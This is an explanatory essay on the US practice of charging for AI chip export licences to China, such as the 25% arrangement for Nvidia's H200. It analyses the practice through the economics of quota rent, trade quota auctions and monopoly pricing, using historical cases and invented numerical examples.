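# What Trade Quota Auctions and Fees Teach About Charging for AI Chip Export Licences

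## How US export licences for AI chips came to carry a price

An export licence is government permission to sell a controlled item to a named buyer abroad. American officials have long granted or refused these licences on grounds of security and foreign policy. They charged exporters nothing for them until August 2025, when the Trump administration let two American chip companies, Nvidia and AMD, resume certain sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 it offered a similar deal for a more powerful Nvidia chip, at 25%.

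Governments have long charged for permission to trade. They have auctioned the right to import farm goods and clothing, and have made exporters pay for a share of a quota. Economists have spent decades studying who gained from these schemes, who paid, and which buyers ended up with the goods. The chip licences raise the same questions, but unlike most import limits, which protect domestic producers, the limit on chips is meant to keep computing power from a rival.

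An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations at once, as training and running AI models requires. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes them. The same chip can serve a shopping site or a weapons laboratory, and American law calls such goods "dual-use". The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict sales abroad that would substantially strengthen another country's military, according to *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for lawmakers. The controls have had an effect. In *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, note that Chinese AI companies themselves call the chip shortage the critical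 bottleneck to their progress.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the export licensing system. It keeps the list of controlled goods, sets out which sales need a licence, and grants or refuses each application. Until January 2026 it reviewed applications to send Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China under a "presumption of denial", which in practice came close to a ban.

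A quota limits how much of a good traders may import or export in a period. Under a tariff-rate quota, importers pay a low duty up to a set quantity and a high duty beyond it. A government that limits quantity must also decide who gets to trade within the limit. It can allocate licences by its own judgement or by past trade, or it can hold a licence auction and sell them to the highest bidders. The US system for chips has a ceiling on quantity, as in a quota, and a charge set as a percentage of value, as in a tariff, but officials choose the buyers case by case instead of holding an auction.

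### From the H20 to the H200

Washington began restricting sales of the strongest AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the limits afterwards. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that met the limits, including the H20. In April 2025 the administration halted H20 exports too, then reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

Soon after the reversal, in August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the H20 and AMD's comparable chip. Many in Washington found this odd, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, told the Associated Press that export controls "aren't bargaining chips".

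The H200, then Nvidia's second-best AI chip, was a larger step. In December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy it. In exchange, the government would receive 25% of what the Congressional Research Service calls "an unspecified sum of money". Trump promised the same approach for AMD, Intel and others. The White House then said that the chips would pass through the United States for a security review on their way from Taiwan, and that the government would collect its 25% as an import tariff.

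The negotiations behind the 25% rate became public a year later. Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia throughout and resigned as chief executive in November 2026, answered lawmakers' questions behind closed doors on 1 December, and two House committees released the transcript on 4 December. "President Trump started at 50 percent, and I thought 50 percent was too high," he told them, in the passage Cameron reproduces. Huang proposed 15%, the rate Nvidia had already accepted for the H20. The president settled on 25%, and Huang agreed. Huang said he would have liked a lower rate, but he called the chance to compete in China "a big gift for us" and estimated the market Nvidia had left behind at about $100 billion a year.

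This is one negotiator's recollection, and the four lawmakers present complained about his testimony, in which he repeatedly said he could not recall key details. It is still the most direct evidence available on how the rate was set, and it describes haggling over a share. Huang did not describe the 25% as based on any estimate of what the permission was worth or of the harm the sales might do.

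### The route of a chip

Two legal instruments put the bargain into effect in January 2026. One is a BIS rule, effective on 15 January, which moved H200-class chips for China from the presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS set it out in the Federal Register (2026). The other is Proclamation 11002, which the president signed on 14 January and which appeared as the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It put a 25% import duty on certain advanced chips from the following day. The BIS rule has no mention of the 25%, and the proclamation has none of export licences. They work together only because of the path that the chip has to take:

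1. Nvidia applies to BIS for a licence, names the Chinese recipient and certifies that the sale meets the rule's conditions.
2. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chip travels to the United States instead of going directly to China.
3. The importer pays a duty of 25% of the chip's value. On a chip with a declared value of $20,000 (a round number for illustration), that is $5,000. Chips for American data centres, research, startups, repairs, consumer and industrial products or public agencies are exempt, so the duty falls mainly, perhaps only, on chips bound for abroad.
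4. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from the batch to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application stated, and the exporter files the laboratory's certificate with BIS.
5. The chip leaves for China under its licence. An importer who sends goods abroad again can often reclaim the duty, a refund known as drawback. The proclamation rules that out in a single sentence, and so the government keeps the money.

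As the third step shows, "25% of sales" is only shorthand, because the duty applies to the value at import, which may differ from the price the Chinese customer finally pays.

If Nvidia shipped chips straight from Taiwan to China, it would avoid the duty but almost certainly lose the licence. The relaxed review covers only exports from the United States, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips that go to China from anywhere else. CNAS concludes that the two measures together amount to a 25% export fee and that the testing stage might get round the constitutional ban on taxing exports, but lawyers dispute whether it does.

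### The conditions and the ceiling

The licence has many conditions besides the payment. The relaxed review is open only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule and that fall below limits on computing power and on how fast the chip exchanges data with its memory. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. For these chips, the exporter must certify that American customers will face no delay in their orders, and that production for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or more advanced chips for American users.

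Other conditions concern who will use the chips. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes and that no such user will have remote access. It must also describe the recipient's physical security and customer screening procedures. If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must list the intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Such a recipient may not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to users not disclosed in the application unless BIS agrees.

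CNAS doubts that exporters can honestly meet the supply condition or verify the conditions on users. Egan and Sanders cite a remark by TSMC's chief executive, made before the rule, that the company's most advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. If factories are already turning customers away, a chip made for China probably displaces another customer's order. On users, they argue that Chinese law obliges companies to assist the military and security services, whatever they have promised an American supplier.

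The total computing power of a given chip shipped to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS's introduction to the rule expresses this limit in units and the binding text in computing power, but the two are equivalent for a single model with fixed specifications. The count runs from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application, so the limit applies over the chip's lifetime, unlike an ordinary quota, which resets each year.

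In a CNAS analysis, Egan and Sanders estimated that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s and assumed that 85% went to American customers. That puts American sales at 1.7 million and the ceiling, which is half of that, at 850,000. Adding AMD's MI325X brings the allowance to nearly 900,000 H200 equivalents, more than twice the 390,000 or so that they expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. The production figure is uncertain because it averages two very different forecasts. The ceiling was unlikely to grow much, because American buyers had moved on to newer chips. BIS wrote it as a policy for reviewing applications, so the administration can approve sales above it or change it at will.

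### What BIS approved and what China let in

In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the 2018 Act to publish the licence files. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), exporters had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) adds that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered both Nvidia and AMD. According to Cameron, nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s, for buyers that included Alibaba and Tencent. That number is about two thirds of the H200 ceiling CNAS had estimated.

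On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

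Much of the reason was that Beijing restricted imports without publishing a ban. According to CNAS, customs authorities reportedly told agents in January that H200s could not enter the country, while officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary" and discussed exceptions for universities and research. Egan and Sanders compare this with China's handling of fertiliser exports in 2021, when it used customs inspections instead of a formal ban, which let it loosen or tighten the flow from week to week.

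In July Beijing loosened it a little, telling Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited amounts. Each company had to apply, stating how many chips it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw the purpose as temporary relief for companies short of chips to train their models, with self-sufficiency still the goal. In August ByteDance and Tencent received 10,000 H200s each, according to Moon's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

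Beijing also attached a condition that was hard to reconcile with the American one. Most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. But BIS had relaxed its review only for users in China and Macau, so the presumption of denial still applied to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

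Economists call a limit binding when it is lower than the quantity that would sell without it. The American ceiling would probably have been binding if China had let the chips in freely, since exporters asked for 3.4 million, though that total covers several models and companies may ask for more than they expect to sell. In practice, China's limit held sales down in 2026, and no American charge applied to it.

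### The halt in November 2026

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On the same call she said that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China", according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter, as Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

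If the duty applied to the full $2.4 billion, the government's share was about $600 million. Sales at that pace would total about $10 billion a year, a tenth of the market Huang described. The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong stockpile, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either the stockpile was smaller than the two sources believed, or Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sales.

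The day before Kress spoke, the administration had tightened a different part of the system. Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them by renting time on them in data centres abroad. A new BIS rule, which took effect at once, requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and other listed countries to identify who is using the chips (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Exporters also need additional licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain them (CyberScoop, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The stated aim is to stop companies from getting round the existing controls through data centres in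 third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*).

The rule carries no charge, but it still affects the price of the licences. For a Chinese AI company, renting a chip in Malaysia is a substitute for importing an H200 to Shanghai, and it avoids the 25% duty and Chinese customs clearance. A licensed import is therefore worth more to the buyer as renting becomes harder.

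The administration has not withdrawn the H200 arrangement. A few days after the halt, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The lawmakers who questioned Huang on 1 December had already asked about Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips. He replied that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted 25% of those sales too. Cameron reports that in the same week President Trump told the New York Post he had thought about taking a government stake in Nvidia.

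## Quota rent: what a limited permission is worth and who collects it

A permission to trade is worth money when buyers want more of a good than the rules allow. The shortage raises the price above what the good costs to supply, so whoever holds the permission can buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one. Economists call the total gain quota rent, which equals the gap between the two prices times the quantity allowed.

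In 1987 American import limits held the domestic price of sugar at 21 to 22 cents a pound, while the world price was 7 to 8 cents. An importer would therefore have paid up to about 15 cents for the right to bring in one pound. *Revenue Estimate for Auctioning Existing Import Quotas* (Parker 1987), a memo for the Congressional Budget Office, multiplied that by a quota of 2 billion pounds and estimated the rent at $300 million a year.

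Quota rent differs from ordinary profit, which a company earns for making and selling a product and would earn even with no limit on trade. Quota rent disappears when the limit does. It also differs from a tariff, which is paid at a rate the government sets. The size of quota rent depends on how badly buyers want the scarce good, and the holder of the permission keeps it unless somebody else takes it. A processing fee covers the cost of handling an application, so an agency that charged $500 for the paperwork would charge the same whether the licence was worth nothing or millions.

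### An invented market for chips

Suppose many companies make the same AI chip and compete for buyers in one foreign country. Each chip costs $30,000 to supply, including a normal profit. Demand is P = 60,000 − Q/10, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of chips sold. The most eager buyer would pay almost $60,000, and each additional 10,000 chips sold lowers the price by $1,000. Competition drives the price down to $30,000, at which buyers take 300,000 chips and nobody earns any rent.

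Now the government caps sales at 100,000 chips, which raises the price to 60,000 − 10,000, or $50,000. A chip still costs $30,000 to supply, so the rent is $20,000 a chip, or $2 billion in total. Buyers lose another $2 billion because they go without 200,000 chips that they valued above cost. An economist judging an import quota would count this second loss as waste, but it is the purpose of an export control, which is meant to deny the rival those chips.

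Next the government adds a charge of 25% of the price, or $12,500 a chip. Sellers keep $37,500 a chip, still well above cost, so they go on selling all 100,000. The price stays at $50,000 because if one seller tried to pass the charge on, buyers would turn to competitors who could profit at that price. The government collects $1.25 billion of the $2 billion.

If the government drops the cap and keeps the charge, sellers need a price of $40,000 to cover the charge and the $30,000 that each chip costs them. At that price buyers take 200,000 chips, 100,000 fewer than in the free market.

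| Rules | Price to buyers | Chips sold | Government collects | Rent left for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no charge | $30,000 | 300,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cap of 100,000 | $50,000 | 100,000 | Nothing | $2 billion |
| Cap of 100,000 and 25% charge | $50,000 | 100,000 | $1.25 billion | $0.75 billion |
| 25% charge, no cap | $40,000 | 200,000 | $2 billion | Nothing |

Without a binding cap, then, a charge reduces sales. Under a binding cap, it transfers money without changing how many chips are sold, but only while the charge is smaller than the rent on each chip, which here is 40% of the price. A 50% charge would end sales in this market, because sellers would need $60,000 a chip and no buyer would pay it. A looser cap lowers the rent, so a smaller charge is enough to reduce sales. With a cap of 250,000 the price is $35,000, and a 25% charge would leave sellers $26,250, less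 than the $30,000 they need. They would sell fewer chips until the price reached $40,000, and the cap would no longer bind.

The H200 duty is a share of the value at import, so the revenue also depends on the value importers declare. If importers in the invented market declared only the $30,000 supply cost, the 25% charge would raise $750 million under the cap instead of $1.25 billion.

A cap can limit trade no matter which government sets it. Because Beijing's restrictions held down H200 purchases in 2026, the American duty probably had little effect on how many chips arrived and would mainly have affected who got the money.

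As the cap tightens, the rent rises and then falls. In the invented market it is zero at 300,000 chips, where the cap no longer matters, peaks at $2.25 billion with a cap of 150,000, and is zero again under a total ban, which leaves no sales to earn it on. The American quota on peanut imports in 1987 was close to a ban, and so small that, by Parker's estimate, a gap of 11 cents a pound produced a rent of only about $220,000. The H200 was in a similar position while BIS refused nearly every application. Permission to export it became valuable to Nvidia, and so worth charging for, only when the government began to grant it.

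### When a tariff and a quota come to the same thing

A duty of $20,000 a chip, with no cap, would also increase the price to $50,000 and cut sales to 100,000, so it is the cap's tariff equivalent. If the government kept the cap and auctioned 100,000 licences to competing bidders, each licence would sell for $20,000, and the auction would raise as much as the duty. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati showed in 1965 that this equivalence holds when every market involved is perfectly competitive, meaning no producer, trader or licence holder is big enough to influence the price.

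Even with perfect competition, a cap and a duty have different effects when demand changes. Suppose buyers become willing to pay $10,000 more for each chip. Under the cap, sales stay at 100,000 and the price rises to $60,000. Under the duty, the price stays at $50,000 and sales double to 200,000. If buyers instead become willing to pay $10,000 less, sales under the cap stay at 100,000 and the price falls to $40,000, while the duty stops trade entirely. Kreinin (1970), in *More on the Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas*, argued that once demand can change, a quota does more economic damage than a tariff. But a quota's rigidity is an advantage for a government trying to limit a rival's computing power, because a jump in Chinese demand would not increase the number of chips sold, as it would under a charge alone.

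Changes in supply abroad can also have a large effect on the rent. US import quotas for 240 million pounds of cheese were worth about $173 million in 1987, when cheese cost $1.26 a pound in the United States and 54 cents on the world market. Two years later the world price had risen to 93 cents, and the Congressional Budget Office's *Economic Assessment of Auctioning Existing Import Quotas* (1989) valued quotas for the same quantity at about $70 million.

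Tariffs and quotas also stop being equivalent when a company has market power. If one company makes all of a product at home, a quota protects it better than a tariff that lets in the same quantity, because customers cannot buy more imports when it raises its price. If one company supplies all the imports, it can raise its price until a licence is worth nothing. Bhagwati's sequel, *More on the Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas* (1968), called this an implicit tariff of zero. Even then, scrapping the quota would let in more goods.

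Traders may have to buy licences before they know how strong demand will be. Suppose the government caps the invented market at 300,000 chips, exactly the free-market quantity. A licence is worthless if demand stays the same, but worth $10,000 if buyers become willing to pay $10,000 more. If both outcomes are equally likely, a bidder would offer up to about $5,000, even though the cap does not restrict trade on the day of the auction. *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues* (Krishna, 1989) calls this a licence's option value. An importer facing a tariff, by contrast, pays only when goods arrive. Parker added that licences sell for more at the start if holders may resell them, because a company with weak orders can then sell its rights to one with strong orders.

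### Exporters: Japanese cars

Quota rent often goes to the exporter. Under a voluntary export restraint, a country limits its own sales to another, usually to avoid harsher restrictions. Japan agreed to one in 1981, when American carmakers were losing market share to imports. It limited car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year from that April, then raised the limit to 1.85 million in 1984 and 2.3 million in 1985.

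Crandall (1987), in *The Effects of U.S. Trade Protection for Autos and Steel*, estimated how much the restraint raised prices. He modelled the price of a standard mix of Japanese cars using Japanese wages, interest rates, steel prices and the value of the yen from 1976 to 1980, before the limit. Americans were charged about $300 more per car than the model predicted in 1981, $1,700 more in 1983 and $2,400 more in 1984, when the list price was $8,500. By then a strong dollar and a recovering American market had made the cap much more restrictive, though Tokyo had barely changed the number of cars allowed. On 1.85 million cars, $2,400 each comes to about $4.4 billion.

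Japanese carmakers kept that money because Tokyo controlled the export rights and did not charge for them. Another estimate, by the economists Jaime de Melo and David Tarr, puts the rent at $8 billion of the $10 billion Americans would have gained if the restraint had ended in 1984. The Cato Institute, a think tank opposed to trade barriers, quotes a passage by the historian Douglas Irwin that reports this estimate. Other published estimates for the mid-1980s start at about $2 billion a year, so the amount is very uncertain, though economists agree much more about who received it.

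This helps to explain why exporters put up with such limits. In an earlier paper on markets with few sellers, Krishna showed that a foreign company would prefer an export restraint to a tariff that cut imports equally, even if the government gave the company the tariff revenue. Under a restraint, companies have less reason to undercut one another. American manufacturers gained as well. Crandall estimated that the restraint raised the price of their own cars by $750 to $1,000 in 1984–85.

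The rent did not last. By early 1987 the yen had risen by 60%, Japanese companies were building more cars in America and the market had stopped growing. Crandall judged the limit "largely irrelevant", although Japan still observed it.

In both the H200 arrangement and the car restraint, the exporter's own government limits sales. The Japanese government left the rent with its carmakers, while the US government takes a share from Nvidia. Because Japan's limit counted cars, its producers shipped larger and more powerful ones, each worth more. Nvidia can't do the same under the BIS ceiling, which counts computing power rather than chips.

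### Licence holders and importers: clothing from Hong Kong

From the 1970s to the 2000s, the Multi-Fibre Arrangement limited how much clothing and cloth developing countries could sell to rich ones. Hong Kong's government gave local manufacturers export licences for free and let them trade the licences with each other. Unusually, this gave the permission to export its own market price, separate from the price of the clothes.

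Parker used that price to estimate the rent on all American clothing imports under the arrangement. He relied on a study by Morris Morkre, a government economist, who had collected the prices of Hong Kong licences for nine types of clothing in 1980. The prices averaged about 20% of the value of the clothes. Parker acknowledged that this figure probably overstated the rent elsewhere, because Hong Kong was the most efficient producer and faced the strictest limits. The prices also covered only the licences that were traded, which became more expensive towards the end of the quota period.

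Licence prices can also mislead by understating the rent. The usual assumption was that the licence holder collected all of it, which follows if everyone in the trade is a small competitor. Krishna and Ling Hui Tan, with a co-author, tested this assumption in *Rent Sharing In the Multi‐Fibre Arrangement* (1994). Suppose a shirt costs $10 in Hong Kong, the licence costs $2, and duty and freight add $3. If the licence holder collects all the rent, an identical shirt should cost $15 in the United States. If it costs $17, somebody on the American side is keeping $2. The researchers compared actual prices in this way, adjusting for differences in quality, and found that American importers seemed to keep a substantial part of the rent.

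A licence price therefore shows only what the licence holder gets. Buyers with bargaining power can keep part of the rent, and no official record will show it. The 25% duty on H200s can be misread in the same way, because it covers Washington's share but not whatever Nvidia and its Chinese customers keep.

Importers can also collect rent when a government gives them the licences. The US Department of Agriculture did this with dairy goods, so most of that rent stayed in the United States. *Administration of an Import Quota*, a textbook chapter, notes that governments often share out such licences by past market share and can use them to reward political supporters.

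### The Treasury: what Washington might have collected in 1987

In the mid-1980s the US government had large budget deficits, and its import limits were sending billions of dollars abroad. Several economists proposed auctioning the import rights. The economist Alan Blinder called auctions an innovation with "no American losers", since the protected industries would keep the same protection and the Treasury would get the rent.

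Parker wrote his memo at the request of the chairman of the House Budget Committee, who wanted to know how much an auction might raise. His answer was about $3.7 billion in 1987. Fred Bergsten and colleagues at the Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, put it at $5.15 billion. Krishna set the two side by side:

| Industry | Congressional Budget Office | Bergsten and colleagues | Gap |
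|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles and clothing | $2.4 billion | $3 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Steel | $0.7 billion | $1.33 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Sugar | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | None |
| Dairy | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | None |
| Machine tools | $0.1 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.22 billion |
| **All five** | **$3.7 billion** | **$5.15 billion** | **$1.45 billion** |

The estimates agree on sugar and dairy, where world prices were published, and diverge where analysts had to infer what the price would have been without a quota. Clothing accounts for $2.2 billion of the lower total, a figure based on Hong Kong licence prices from 1980. Both totals exclude cars because Washington had never formally agreed to Japan's limit on its car exports and so had no rights to auction. Bergsten's team separately estimated the car rent at $2.2 billion for 1987, which is hard to reconcile with Crandall's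 view that the limit no longer mattered by then.

A far larger estimate came from the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer protection agency. Tarr (1989), in *A General Equilibrium Analysis of the Welfare and Employment Effects*, estimated that foreigners collected $14.21 billion a year in rent on cars, steel, textiles and clothing, more than two thirds of what the limits cost American consumers. He included cars and used conditions in 1984, when the dollar was very strong. He also estimated that quotas raised the price of imported textiles and clothing by more than 40%, about double Parker's figure for clothing. The rent on a quota is the difference between two prices, one of which nobody observes, so estimates based on different reasonable assumptions about that price can differ by a factor of several.

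Both 1987 totals assumed that foreign governments would keep limiting their exports after losing the rent. Parker doubted this. Those governments had accepted voluntary restraints partly because their own producers earned more under them. Without that benefit, they might abandon the agreements and let producers export as much as they could sell, which would end the scarcity and leave no rent to auction. The chip licences do not have this weakness, because the same government sets the limit and collects the charge.

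The money could also vanish quickly for other reasons, as it did in steel. By 1989 a weaker dollar and more efficient American mills had reduced imports to the permitted level, and Japan, South Korea and the European Community were not expected to fill their quotas. The Congressional Budget Office expected a steel auction to raise nothing in 1990, and it cut its total estimate for all industries to $2.6 billion.

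Both totals also assumed perfect competition, under which foreign suppliers cannot raise their prices in response to an auction and bidders cannot collude to keep their bids down. Several of the markets were not perfectly competitive. For example, nearly all the Swiss-type cheese that Finland sold to America under the quota came from one cooperative. Krishna warned that the estimates might be far too high wherever a few companies dominate supply, because a producer that sets its own price can take the rent before anyone can bid for it. She did not claim that real auctions would raise nothing, since uncertainty alone gives a licence some value.

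## Charging for licences when one company sells the chips

Krishna's warning about concentrated supply applies to the H200 because only Nvidia makes it. AMD and several Chinese companies sell rival chips, but anyone who wants an H200 pays the price Nvidia sets. Krishna showed that in such a market a government may earn nothing by auctioning licences to the buyers, however scarce the goods are. Washington instead charges a share of the sale, which can raise a lot of money from a single seller.

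### Why an auction among buyers earns nothing

Suppose the invented market has the same demand, P = 60,000 − Q/10, but one company makes all the chips, at a cost of $10,000 each. Without a cap, it earns the most profit by selling 250,000 chips at $35,000 each. Its gross margin, the part of the price left after production costs, is then 71%, close to the 75% that Nvidia reported across all its products for the quarter that ended in July 2026.

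Now the government caps sales at 100,000 and auctions the licences. In Krishna's model, a licence entitles the holder to buy one unit at the seller's price, and events happen in a fixed order. The government sets the quota, the company sets its price, and then buyers bid for licences. The company can therefore work out in advance what each price will do to the bidding:

1. Buyers will take 100,000 chips if each costs them $50,000 in total. If the company charges $35,000, competition for licences pushes their price to $15,000. At any chip price below $50,000, the licence makes up the difference.
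2. The company therefore sells 100,000 chips at any price up to $50,000. Each extra dollar on the price brings in another $100,000, loses no customers and takes a dollar off the value of a licence.
3. Above $50,000, buyers want fewer than 100,000 chips and the cap stops mattering. The company is already charging more than the $35,000 it would choose in an open market, so a further rise costs more in lost sales than it brings in.
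4. The company charges exactly $50,000, and a licence is worth nothing.

The company makes $4 billion and the auction raises nothing. The same reasoning applies to any cap below 250,000. Krishna wrote in the abstract of the paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1990, that licence sales "will never raise any revenue" if the markets are segmented, meaning that nobody can resell the good from one market to another. She credited this case to earlier economists, among them Wendy Takacs, who had drawn it as a diagram in 1987. Krishna's own contribution was to show that licence sales often raise nothing even when resale is possible.

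### When buyers can resell

If traders can move chips freely between countries, the company has to charge one price everywhere. Raising that price to capture the value of licences in the capped market then reduces its sales in the others. Krishna found that this leads the company to hold back, and so leave the licences some value, only when the quota is very tight.

In her example, buyers in the capped market take N/P^e units at price P, and buyers elsewhere take n/P^e. N and n measure the sizes of the two markets, and e is the elasticity of demand, so a 1% rise in price cuts sales by about e%. Each unit costs c to make.

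1. With no quota, the company's best price is ce/(e − 1).
2. With a binding quota of V, the company earns (P − c)(V + n/P^e). A higher price loses no sales in the capped market, only elsewhere. Profit goes on rising with the price as long as V + n/P^e is greater than e(P − c)n/P^(e+1).
3. A licence becomes worthless at the price where buyers in the capped market want exactly V units, so that V = N/P^e. Putting this into step 2 and setting the two sides equal gives 1 + N/n = e(P − c)/P, and so P = ce/(e − 1 − N/n).
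4. Sales in the capped market at that price, divided by sales there under free trade, come to ((e − 1 − N/n)/(e − 1))^e.

A licence has value only if the quota is tighter than this fraction. With an elasticity of 3 and two markets of equal size, the fraction is (1/2)^3, or one eighth, so the government would have to cut imports by more than 87.5% before its auction raised any money.

| Elasticity | Capped market a quarter the size of the rest | Half the size | Equal size |
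|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 25% | Licences never have value |
| 3 | 67% | 42% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 72% | 51% | 24% |

The percentages fall as the capped market grows, because a company will raise its price worldwide for a large market but not for a small one. China would be one of the smaller markets. Huang put the Chinese market at $100 billion a year, while Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter to October 2026 alone, assuming no data centre computing revenue from China. China would therefore be a little under a quarter the size of the rest, and at an elasticity of 3, licences would have value under any cap below about 69% of free sales. BIS approved roughly a quarter of the chips that exporters asked to sell, so if H200s could move freely, a licence to buy one would probably be worth something.

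An American dealer would need its own export licence to undercut Nvidia in Shanghai, so the segmented case is the closer fit, though not a perfect one. Renting is a partial substitute for resale, because Nvidia cannot charge a Chinese company much more than the cost of using the same chip in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres therefore gives Nvidia more pricing power.

Krishna, in *Making Altruism Pay in Auction Quotas*, suggested recovering the licence revenue by giving the producer a share of it. A company that receives half the revenue gains only 50 cents per capped unit from a one-dollar price rise, but still loses as many customers elsewhere. In the example with equal markets and an elasticity of 3, a half share lifts the threshold from 12.5% to about 42% of free sales. Krishna found that such sharing can even leave everyone at least as well off as under free trade.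 However, it works only if the company charges a single world price. If the company can set a separate price in each market, raising the price in the capped one loses it no customers elsewhere, so it does so until no licence revenue is left, unless it receives all of that revenue.

### Timing and uncertain demand

The zero also depends on the company setting its price before the licences sell. Suppose buyers get their licences first, at $30,000 each. They are then willing to pay $30,000 less for each chip than before, and the company's best choice is to sell 100,000 chips at $20,000. Buyers still pay $50,000 in total, but the government now collects $3 billion and the company makes a profit of $1 billion.

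That outcome requires buyers to believe they could always get another licence at the going price. If they understand that the number is fixed, many outcomes are stable. In the invented market, the licence price could be anything from zero to $30,000, with the company setting its chip price so that chip and licence together cost $50,000. Krishna's own analysis of this order of moves, which allowed for resale, also produced a range of possible licence prices, including zero unless the quota was very tight. She conceded that this made the zero result less compelling. Krishna (1993) stressed in a later survey, *Theoretical Implications of Imperfect Competition on Quota License Prices and Auctions*, that timing and the details of a scheme can greatly affect the outcome of a trade policy.

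A licence also keeps its option value if the company must set its price before it knows how strong demand will be. Suppose, as before, that buyers are equally likely to pay what they pay now or $10,000 more. Charging $60,000 would lose every customer if demand stayed the same, and even a small rise above $50,000 would cost the company more than it was likely to gain. The company would therefore keep its price at $50,000, bidders would again offer about $5,000 a licence, and the auction would raise $500 million. If the company could change its price as soon as demand changed, it would take most of that money for itself.

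### Charging the seller instead

In Krishna's analysis, the government of an importing country tries to collect money from a foreign monopolist. The United States is the monopolist's own government, and the buyers are abroad. Her account of pricing still applies, because a single seller facing a cap will raise its price until it captures the whole scarcity value. An auction among buyers would then raise nothing, but a percentage charge on the sale would take a share of the higher price. The charge also does not depend on who moves first.

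Without a cap, a 25% levy has a modest effect on sales and price in the invented market. The company keeps three quarters of the price, so it behaves as if each chip cost $13,333 to make. It sells about 7% fewer chips, roughly 233,000 instead of 250,000, and raises the price from $35,000 to about $36,700.

This result depends heavily on the shape of demand, which nobody knows for AI chips in China. On the example's straight demand line, buyers become more sensitive to price as it rises, which discourages the company from passing the levy on. If the elasticity is instead 2 at every price, the company raises its price by a third and sells 44% fewer chips. Buyers' greater price sensitivity at the start explains only part of the gap, because a curve with a constant elasticity of 1.4, which matches the straight line at the starting point of 250,000 chips and $35,000, still gives a fall of about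 a third. An uncapped levy could therefore restrict China's computing power negligibly or severely.

A cap removes most of that uncertainty. With sales limited to 100,000, the company would like to sell far more at any ordinary levy, so it fills the cap and charges $50,000:

| Levy | Price to buyers | Chips sold | Treasury collects | Company keeps, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | 100,000 | Nothing | $4 billion |
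| 15% | $50,000 | 100,000 | $0.75 billion | $3.25 billion |
| 25% | $50,000 | 100,000 | $1.25 billion | $2.75 billion |
| 50% | $50,000 | 100,000 | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
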